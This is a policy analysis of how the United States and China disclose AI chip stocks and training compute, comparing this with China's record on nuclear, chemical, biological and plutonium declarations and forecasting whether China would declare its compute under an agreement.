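Disclosure has generally declined. A Stanford-led team scores leading AI companies on transparency, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall reflects new questions and a different set of companies, but even on a generous reading, the scores give no evidence that companies are becoming more open.

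Companies disclose more about their chips in securities filings, because American law punishes them for misleading investors. When the cloud company CoreWeave prepared to sell shares in March 2025, it declared more than 250,000 Nvidia chips in 32 data centres, with about 360 megawatts of power. At the 1.2 kilowatts per H100 that Scher and Thiergart use, 250,000 chips would need 300 megawatts, which is roughly consistent with the declared power.

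Most filings are less specific. Cloud companies usually report what they spend on data centres, and Nvidia reports its sales in dollars. For the year to January 2025, it reported $115 billion in data-centre revenue and $17 billion in sales of all kinds to customers billed in China and Hong Kong. But the billing address may not be where the goods go. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue that year, while less than 2 percent of its goods went there.

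Publicly listed Chinese companies publish similar financial figures. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The developers Zhipu and MiniMax gave details of their computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek is privately owned and doesn't have to publish such figures.

Yet DeepSeek made one of the most detailed declarations of a training run by any company. Its December 2024 report on its V3 model gave the following figures:

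- 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips
- 2.788 million chip-hours for the full training, including 2.664 million for the main run
- $5.576 million in total, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour

The report also gave the size of the model and its training data, so outsiders can test whether the figures fit together. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active parameter (one of the numbers the model uses to process a given word) and each token, or fragment of text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

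6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That works out to about 340 trillion operations a second per chip over 2.664 million chip-hours, or roughly a third of the H800's peak speed at 16-bit precision. DeepSeek did much of the work at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high and the same speed is only about a sixth of it. Both fractions are achievable, so the declared hours are plausible for the declared model, though the calculation can't rule out that DeepSeek misstated both the hours and the model.

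The figures for the V3 run reveal little about DeepSeek's total spending or compute. DeepSeek said the $5.6 million covered only that run and excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for the cost of competing with American laboratories. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s. If so, the V3 run used about 4 percent of them.

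V3 would also have fallen below every compute threshold described above for the most advanced models. Its training run used 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek disclosed the run voluntarily, probably because its low cost was good publicity.

Chinese laboratories have since followed this example only in part. MiniMax reported in June 2025 that one stage of training its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost about $535,000. In July Moonshot published the size of its Kimi K2 model and the amount of training data, which imply about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, but it did not publish the total chip-hours. In September DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into its reasoning model R1 at $294,000, a figure it had left out of the first R1 paper eight months earlier.

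### Estimates from outside

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, estimates much of what companies don't disclose. It estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed.

Epoch estimates the world's stock of AI chips mainly from sales. It combines the financial reports of companies such as Nvidia with estimates of prices and production, then converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents. In early 2026 it put the total at more than 15 million. By that estimate, the Chinese ministry's figure of about 1.6 million would be roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

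Epoch studies individual sites using company announcements, building permits and satellite images. It uses the cooling equipment on the roof to estimate how much heat a building can remove, and so how much power its chips can use. The method resembles counting missile silos, except that American companies often announce their largest projects.

Epoch has less evidence on China. Its 2025 study of about 500 large AI computing systems found that 75 percent of their combined performance was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. The study covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of such capacity worldwide. If Chinese owners announce a smaller proportion of their systems than owners elsewhere do, China's true share is higher. Epoch's public database lists the Chinese systems without their names.

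The ministry's total and Epoch's survey suggest similar Chinese shares, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they cover different dates and machines. Both could also miss smuggled chips.

### Facts deliberately withheld

In the United States, companies keep most of the secrets about compute, and the government has recently added some of its own. The capability test in the June 2026 order is classified. According to the Asia Society, officials also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, to pause publishing its evaluations while agencies implement the order. Export control law keeps licence applications confidential, so the government doesn't routinely publish how many chips it has approved for China.

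China has become more secretive about its fastest supercomputers. It used to enter them in the Top500, a public ranking by speed, and held first place for years. After the United States sanctioned several Chinese supercomputing centres in 2019 and 2021, China stopped entering its newest systems. Western specialists learned about at least two of them mainly from Chinese scientific papers and conference talks.

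Export controls give Chinese companies a similar reason to hide their AI chips. DeepSeek could safely name the H800 because Nvidia had designed it to comply with the American rules of 2022, and sales to China were legal until October 2023. Selling the H100 there always required a licence. A laboratory that admitted to training on H100s in China could expose its supplier to prosecution and itself to sanctions.

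Declaring Chinese chips could also expose a company to legal risk. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's advanced Ascend chips risked breaking American law, because the chips had probably been made with American technology without permission. Beijing has pressed companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese ones. A Chinese company could therefore have reason to hide foreign chips from its own government too.

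US export rules keep changing, which makes disclosure riskier. Washington has loosened its controls enough to allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H200. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes this as part of a gradual easing between the two countries. The H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy in November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He said Chinese companies had ordered few while they tried to develop their own.

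AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department tightened the rules again on 16 November, this time including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. A laboratory that had disclosed renting such chips a month earlier would have pointed officials to the arrangement. Under Biden's cloud proposal, Washington would have learned about large runs on American companies' machines without relying on the Chinese customer to disclose them.

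### The 2026 dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society reports that the Geneva talks didn't continue after the change of president in Washington.

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, although only the Chinese government listed it among the summit's results. Officials then developed it alongside the trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September exchanges as part of economic and trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Bessent led them for the United States, rather than the arms control officials who handle nuclear treaties.

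After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new name.

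Neither government has publicly defined what counts as an incident. New START, by contrast, specified which events each side had to report, when, and on what form. The public statements about the AI channel do not say who would staff it or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes analysts who still see some value in the channel. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that the two governments can use it without trusting each other first, as long as they recognise that they share some weaknesses. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts they will use it effectively and points out that it leaves out private companies. That omission would also matter for any declaration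 of compute.

The next round of the dialogue was due in November. Bessent's agenda included sharing testing methods and setting up direct alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to EconoTimes, it also included checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary didn't list these subjects. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the round.

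Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes beyond the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons, but its scope is unclear, because Bessent applied it first to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations. Because the rule concerns how armed forces use AI, neither country could confirm the other's compliance by counting its chips.

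None of these arrangements covers chips or training runs. Each government could learn from a shared testing method how the other judges a model's dangers, but not how much compute training the model took. An alert about a serious incident could omit the model's size and where its developer trained it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details. It would be hard to share site lists and chip counts without revealing such details.

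The Trump administration has also set a limit on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in September that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). This seems to rule out reporting to an international body, as in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, but not a confidential exchange between the two governments.

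### Disclosure in the two countries compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National total | None published | About 1,590 exaFLOPS of AI computing at the end of 2025, released to everyone. Outsiders can't check it without a list of sites |
| Training runs, by law | No federal duty since January 2025. State laws require safety frameworks and incident reports, but not compute figures | Security and algorithm filings to the Cyberspace Administration, with no compute threshold |
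| Training runs, under EU law | Notice to the Commission above 10²⁵ operations, and compute figures on request. Officials can demand documents, but the public can't see them | The same for models offered in Europe |
| Training runs, by choice | Rare for closed models. Outsiders can only estimate the compute | Chip-hours or cost from a few laboratories. Outsiders can test whether the figures are consistent, but not whether they are complete |
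| Chips, by company | Mostly spending and sales in dollars, with an occasional chip count, to investors. Securities law penalises false statements | Spending by listed companies, to investors. Chip types and origins are often hidden |
| Chips and training runs, to the other government | No agreed reporting | No agreed reporting |

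## What the nuclear record predicts about AI declarations

China's silence about its warheads is weak evidence that it would refuse to declare AI chips, because several different explanations fit that silence about equally well. Its response to other requests for numbers is better evidence. Since 1997, China has filed chemical declarations under a treaty that binds all its members, but it has broken off two sets of voluntary reports and has resumed only one. The American record suggests that the United States would report in detail for as long as the other side did the same, and would publish figures intermittently.

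### Growing and shrinking arsenals

Comparing the two countries directly is partly unfair because their arsenals were at different stages. The United States published its stockpile history in 2010, after the total had fallen 84 percent from its 1967 peak. It published no total while its arsenal was growing. China also publishes no total, and its arsenal has more than doubled since 2019.

Britain and France both became more secretive when they decided to expand their arsenals. Britain had planned to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. In March 2021, the UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* raised the ceiling to 260 and ended the publication of figures for operational warheads, deployed warheads and deployed missiles. Britain had previously declared a limit of 120 operational warheads in total, with up to 40 warheads and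 eight missiles on each submarine, according to RUSI's *Going Ballistic*.

France did the same in a single speech on 2 March 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron ordered more warheads and announced that France would stop giving figures for its arsenal, which outsiders estimate at about 290 (Flatoff, 2026, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*). The increase will be the first since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*. The Estonian research institute ICDS (2026) notes that France had been reducing its arsenal and disclosing its size since the beginning of the century.

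The British government justified ambiguity much as China has, arguing that it complicates an aggressor's calculations and makes a first strike less tempting. Britain has a free press and a parliament that questions ministers about defence, so a government can reach this position without China's political system. That makes it harder to attribute China's silence to Communist Party secrecy alone.

But growth doesn't explain all of the secrecy. The United States kept its totals secret throughout the quarter-century after 1967, though its stockpile shrank for most of that period, and the first Trump administration withheld a 2018 figure that was lower than the previous year's. China also published no total when its earlier buildup stopped, which by Zhang's account happened in the 1980s, so its secrecy could continue after the present buildup ends.

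Britain and France also expanded their arsenals because they thought the world had become more dangerous, and that belief may have caused their secrecy too. And France's decision came after a wider decline in openness. In 2023 the Federation of American Scientists counted four of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and Britain, as becoming less open.

The link between growth and secrecy also fails for AI compute, which is growing fast in both countries, yet China publishes a total. It probably does so because more computing power counts as an economic achievement, while more warheads are hard to reconcile with a promise to keep only the minimum.

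### Three explanations and their predictions

China may keep the size of its nuclear stockpile secret out of habit, because officials treat military figures as secret whether or not a particular number would do harm. It may also be protecting a weaker force, since an enemy that can't count its missiles can't be sure of destroying them all. Or it may give no number because no treaty has ever required it to declare its warheads and Washington would give it nothing in return.

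Chinese statements offer some support for the last two explanations. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) warns that "inappropriate transparency may also undermine strategic stability", which fits the idea that secrecy protects a weaker force. It also insists that verification measures "should not be developed away from the specific treaties", which fits the idea that China is secretive because no treaty requires it to disclose. But a government that was secretive by habit could use the same arguments as cover.

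The table sets out what each explanation implies for AI. These predictions are inferences. No Chinese official has stated them.

| Explanation | Public national total | Confidential exchange with Washington | Notices of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General secrecy | Refusal, once officials regard chips as military | Refusal, or a list with gaps | Refusal |
| Protecting a weaker force | Possible, if it reveals no sites or suppliers | Possible for totals, unlikely for lists of sites | Possible, if notices omit the location and the methods |
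| No binding duty | Publication when it suits the government, with no promise to continue | Possible under an agreement with equal duties | Possible under an agreement with equal duties |

The weaker-force explanation needs some adjustment for chips, because the United States can hurt China's AI industry by cutting off its supplies, while an attacker could also bomb or sabotage a data centre. A list of chips by type would show how many American chips had reached China despite the export controls, and how far Chinese factories had replaced them. American officials could use it to find gaps in the controls. A single total in exaFLOPS would reveal almost none of this.

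All three explanations could be partly true. China's habit of secrecy probably began when its nuclear force was weak, and the lack of any treaty has allowed the habit to continue.

### What nuclear silence adds to a forecast

Evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if one of them made that evidence more likely than the other did. Bayes' rule expresses this as a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under explanation A ÷ its probability under explanation B)

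The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster considers only two explanations, general secrecy and the protection of a weaker force, and thinks they are equally likely. The chance that China would publish no warhead total is 0.95 if general secrecy is correct and 0.90 if China is protecting a weaker force. If China publishes no total, the odds of general secrecy rise from 1 to 1.06 (0.95 divided by 0.90), and its probability rises from 50 percent to about 51.

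Now suppose the forecaster learns that China publishes a national total for its AI computing power. A government that is secretive by habit might do this with probability 0.2, and one that hides only its weak points might do it with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.33, which lowers the odds of general secrecy to 0.35, a probability of about 26 percent.

A forecast also requires an estimate of how likely each kind of government would be to declare its chips. Suppose the chance that China would give the United States a chip total under an agreement is 10 percent under general secrecy and 40 percent under the weaker-force explanation.

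| Evidence so far | General secrecy | Protecting a weaker force | Forecast that China declares a chip total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| No published warhead total | 51% | 49% | 25% |
| Published computing totals as well | 26% | 74% | 32% |

China's silence about its nuclear stockpile changes the forecast by less than half a percentage point, while the computing totals change it by more than seven. The length of that silence adds little evidence because each year without a number follows from the same policy, so 60 such years are closer to one observation than to 60.

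The forecast depends heavily on the 0.2 chance of publication under general secrecy. A government could be very secretive about its armed forces while boasting about its data centres. If the chance were 0.5 instead, the forecast would rise, but only to 26 percent. Whether Beijing sees AI chips as industrial equipment or as a military asset therefore matters more to the forecast than how it has handled its warheads.

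Even if the forecaster became certain that China was only protecting a weaker force, the chance of a declaration would rise only to 40 percent, the figure the example assigns to such a government. Raising it further would take evidence about how China responds to agreements.

### Chinese declarations under other agreements

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides the best evidence that China will hand over detailed lists. The treaty, in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires every member to declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit some of these plants.

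According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Overview*, in 1997 China declared small facilities that had produced chemical warfare agents, and their destruction has since been verified. China thereby admitted to a military programme of its own. Most of what it declares now is civilian industry. The latest figure, from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023), is 1,450 plant sites for 2022. Of these, 1,390 were large enough for inspection, about 28 percent of all inspectable sites in the world.

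China had received 710 inspections by March 2025, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The total includes inspections of chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China in 1945. These accounted for 146 of the first 621 inspections.

These are the Chinese government's own counts, but the inspectors' records support its claim that it files on time. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that China filed its declarations for 2024 on 12 and 21 March 2025, before the 31 March deadline. The United States filed on 17 and 28 March. Both also met the deadline the following year, along with 70 other countries.

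China's chemical declarations are an especially relevant precedent for chips because the office that runs them sits in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also publishes the national computing totals. The office already collects data from more than a thousand plants through an online system and prepares the results for an international body. If Beijing decided to declare its data centres, it would have officials who know how to do it.

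But China has less to lose from chemical declarations. It says it has no chemical weapons, so it has no chemical deterrent to protect, and a visit to a pesticide factory reveals little about its armed forces. China also has a reason to support the treaty, which obliges Japan to clear up the chemical weapons it abandoned in China.

A country can report on time every year and still leave out what matters most, as the United States accuses China of doing with biological weapons. Since 1987, members of the treaty banning those weapons have exchanged yearly reports on relevant laboratories and past programmes. The reports are a political commitment, and no inspectors check them. China has sent one every year since 1989. The US State Department (2025) assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, with production at two sites in Beijing and Lingbao,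 and that China's reports have never mentioned the programme. The department's public report doesn't include the evidence for this assessment. A country could similarly leave military data centres out of a declaration of its AI chips.

A list can also be incomplete because a country chooses which sites to put on it, as China does under its nuclear safeguards agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, but the recognised nuclear powers don't have to accept inspections at every site. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor classifies China's agreement, signed in 1988, as a voluntary offer. China has put forward 30 facilities, including power reactors, research reactors and a uranium enrichment plant. The foreign ministry's summary of them doesn't mention the two large breeder reactors. China might offer its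 commercial data centres for inspection on similar terms, and its list could be accurate but omit the most sensitive sites.

The plutonium reports are the least encouraging precedent, and in some ways the closest. Like AI chips, civilian plutonium has peaceful uses but could serve military ones. Guidelines dating from 1998 call for nine countries to send the IAEA a yearly figure for their civilian stocks. China reported 13.8 kilograms for the end of 2010, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), and 40.9 kilograms for the end of 2016. The IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017) records that China sent the 2016 figure on 18 September 2017. Eight further Chinese reports were missing by March 2026, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

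At 3 to 4 kilograms per warhead, 40.9 kilograms would be enough for 10 to 14 warheads at most, so the old reports revealed very little. Later reports could have revealed much more once the breeder reactors were running. The timing suggests that China reported the number only while it was harmless, though a bureaucratic or diplomatic reason could also explain the lapse.

China stopped reporting to the United Nations arms register because of a dispute over Taiwan, not out of secrecy. Governments use the register, set up in 1992, to report their yearly imports and exports of seven types of conventional weapon. China took part at first but withdrew in November 1998 because the United States had been listing its arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as a Chinese province. *China pulls out of Arms Register over Taiwan* (Deen, 1998) reported that China would not return unless Washington left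 Taiwan out. The next American report listed 355 weapons exports to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association.

The boycott lasted nine years. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later said the problem was solved because the country China objected to had stopped the practice. China rejoined in September 2007 and agreed to report its military spending to the United Nations every year, according to the ministry's *Remarks on China's Participation in the UN Military Transparency Mechanism* (2007).

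An AI agreement could run into the same dispute. Inspectors would want to compare a chip declaration with sales records, many of them from Taiwanese manufacturers. If those records reached an international body under Taiwan's name, Beijing might withdraw, even if it was willing to declare its own chips. Negotiators might avoid this by having companies report instead of governments.

China's closest precedent for announcing a training run is its advance notice of missile launches. In 2009 China and Russia agreed to notify each other before launching ballistic missiles or space rockets, and in December 2020 they extended the agreement by ten years. China has no standing agreement of this kind with the United States, though it did warn Washington before its Pacific missile test in September 2024. Satellites can detect a launch anyway, so the notice reveals little and reduces the risk that somebody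 mistakes a test for an attack. A training run can't be seen from outside, so announcing one would reveal more and do less to prevent a false alarm.

| Request | Duty | China's record | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical declarations | Treaty with inspections | Declarations every year, and 710 inspections by March 2025 | No binding duty elsewhere |
| Biological reports | Political commitment, no inspections | Yearly since 1989, but incomplete according to Washington | General secrecy, if Washington is right |
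| Nuclear safeguards | Agreement covering sites China chooses | 30 civilian facilities offered | Protecting a weaker force |
| Civilian plutonium | Voluntary guidelines | None since the figure for 2016 | Protecting a weaker force, or general secrecy |
| Arms register | Voluntary | Stopped in 1998, resumed in 2007 | None of the three |
| Launch notices | Agreement with Russia, case by case for others | In force since 2009, and notice of the 2024 test | No binding duty elsewhere |

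General secrecy is the weakest explanation for this record, because it predicts that China would resist most of these requests. The record better fits the explanation that China withholds information when it has no duty to report. China has kept reporting where a treaty bound both sides, and both of its interruptions came where reporting was voluntary.

However, governments choose which treaties to join, so China may have accepted binding duties only where it had little to hide. In that case, the duties didn't cause the reporting. China has never accepted a binding duty to declare the size of a force it relies on for its security, so nobody has seen how it would behave under one.

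### The same test for the United States

The American record is also a better guide to what form a declaration would take than to whether one would be made. The United States has published its warhead total when an administration wanted to, and stopped when it didn't. It gave Russia far more detail under New START, but withheld its own data within weeks of Russia's suspension. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, it even skipped its civilian plutonium report for 2023, then resumed with the one for 2024.

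Reciprocity is already part of the American debate about AI. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who was asked whether the United States would consider pausing AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. He was talking about a pause, which is a much bigger concession than a declaration, but an administration that thinks this way is unlikely to give Beijing a list of data centres without getting one back.

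So far the United States has been less open than China about official compute totals, although the nuclear record would suggest the opposite. None of the explanations for Chinese nuclear secrecy accounts for this well. The United States has the larger stock of chips, so it isn't protecting a weaker force, and its companies tell investors a good deal about their hardware. The simplest explanation is that no law requires anyone to collect a national total. A government can therefore lack a figure because it has no interest in collecting one or no legal authority to do so, and outsiders should allow for this possibility when a Chinese figure is missing.

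Private ownership of AI compute makes voluntary publication harder for the US government than it was with warheads, because officials can't release figures they don't have. Private ownership matters less under a treaty, because Congress can pass a law requiring companies to report, as it did for chemicals. The Biden administration required companies to report large training runs without such a law.

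The United States is most likely to make a lasting declaration under a binding agreement, but such an agreement would need either a new law or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Publishing a total without one would be easier to start, but also much easier to stop.

### The case that China would refuse

Even if chips are unlike warheads, there is reason to expect China to refuse to declare its AI compute, because the same government faces the same rival from a weaker position. China has never given the United States an itemised list of any force it considers vital, even when its arsenal was small and a low number would have supported its diplomacy.

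AI compute is also becoming something China hides. China stopped competing for prestige in the public supercomputer ranking once American sanctions made disclosure risky. The plutonium reports followed a similar course. On this view, today's computing totals are of little use to a forecaster, because Beijing could stop publishing them as soon as they became useful to Washington.

An agreement might not solve the problem either. Scher and colleagues built their draft treaty around verification because they assume the parties don't trust each other. But a weaker state has the most to fear from verification, since inspectors learn where its chips are and who supplied them. Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control predicts that states in this position will often prefer to keep competing. China also holds that verification must belong to a specific treaty. It could use this rule to postpone any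 declaration until a treaty exists, and then negotiate for years. It already puts off joining nuclear disarmament talks until conditions are "ripe", a term its 2025 white paper doesn't define.

This argument is convincing for a detailed list of sites and chip types, but less so for a national total or a short notice about a training run, which would give American officials little they could use against China.

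### The case that the nuclear gap is a poor guide

The opposing case is that China already discloses some information of strategic value. It publishes a national computing total, some of its laboratories have published the size of individual training runs, and its government reports on more than a thousand chemical plants to an international body every year. Its nuclear secrecy is the exception, and it covers weapons whose survival may depend on an enemy's uncertainty.

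Chips don't depend on uncertainty in that way. A rival that learned China had two million AI chips instead of 1.6 million could not use the number to destroy them. China's weaker position could even favour an agreement, because China would learn more about the larger American programme than it revealed about its own.

Some published work supports this more hopeful view, though it mostly addresses whether verification is feasible. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying AI development need be no harder than the verification that nuclear inspectors managed. That preparation would include developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and setting up an early, incomplete verification system with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments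 wanted to.

Chinese experts are taking part in this work. In a joint paper published in November 2026, Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, describe three complementary approaches: oversight, technical proof, and monitoring through computing infrastructure. They warn that practical arrangements will need more research and government involvement. The Chinese foreign ministry also says that China has long studied nuclear disarmament verification and supports an international expert group on it. This research shows interest and competence, but it does not commit Beijing to anything.

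China has let an international organisation rely on instruments in its territory. It agreed to build 11 stations and a laboratory for the network that detects nuclear tests, and has finished all but one. Six of the stations had been certified by October 2025, although the test ban treaty is not in force. The network monitors every country, so hosting it doesn't single China out. Sensors in data centres would be more intrusive, but an arrangement that treated American and Chinese sites identically would at least resemble one China has already accepted.

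The arguments for and against expecting China to refuse conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different declarations. The evidence that China would refuse is strongest for lists of sites given to Washington, while the evidence that it would agree is strongest for totals and for reports that every member of an agreement must file. Notices of training runs fall in between. China's agreement with Russia on notice of missile launches suggests it might accept them, but it has no standing equivalent with the United States.

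A forecaster would learn more from several possible events than from another year of China's silence about its nuclear stockpile. If China resumed its plutonium reports, general secrecy would look less likely. If it stopped publishing computing totals after a new round of export controls, the weaker-force explanation would gain support. The most useful test would be a US offer to exchange national chip totals in confidence, with equal obligations and no list of sites. China would lose little by accepting. If it still refused, and no dispute over Taiwan or trade explained the refusal, general secrecy would become much more plausible.
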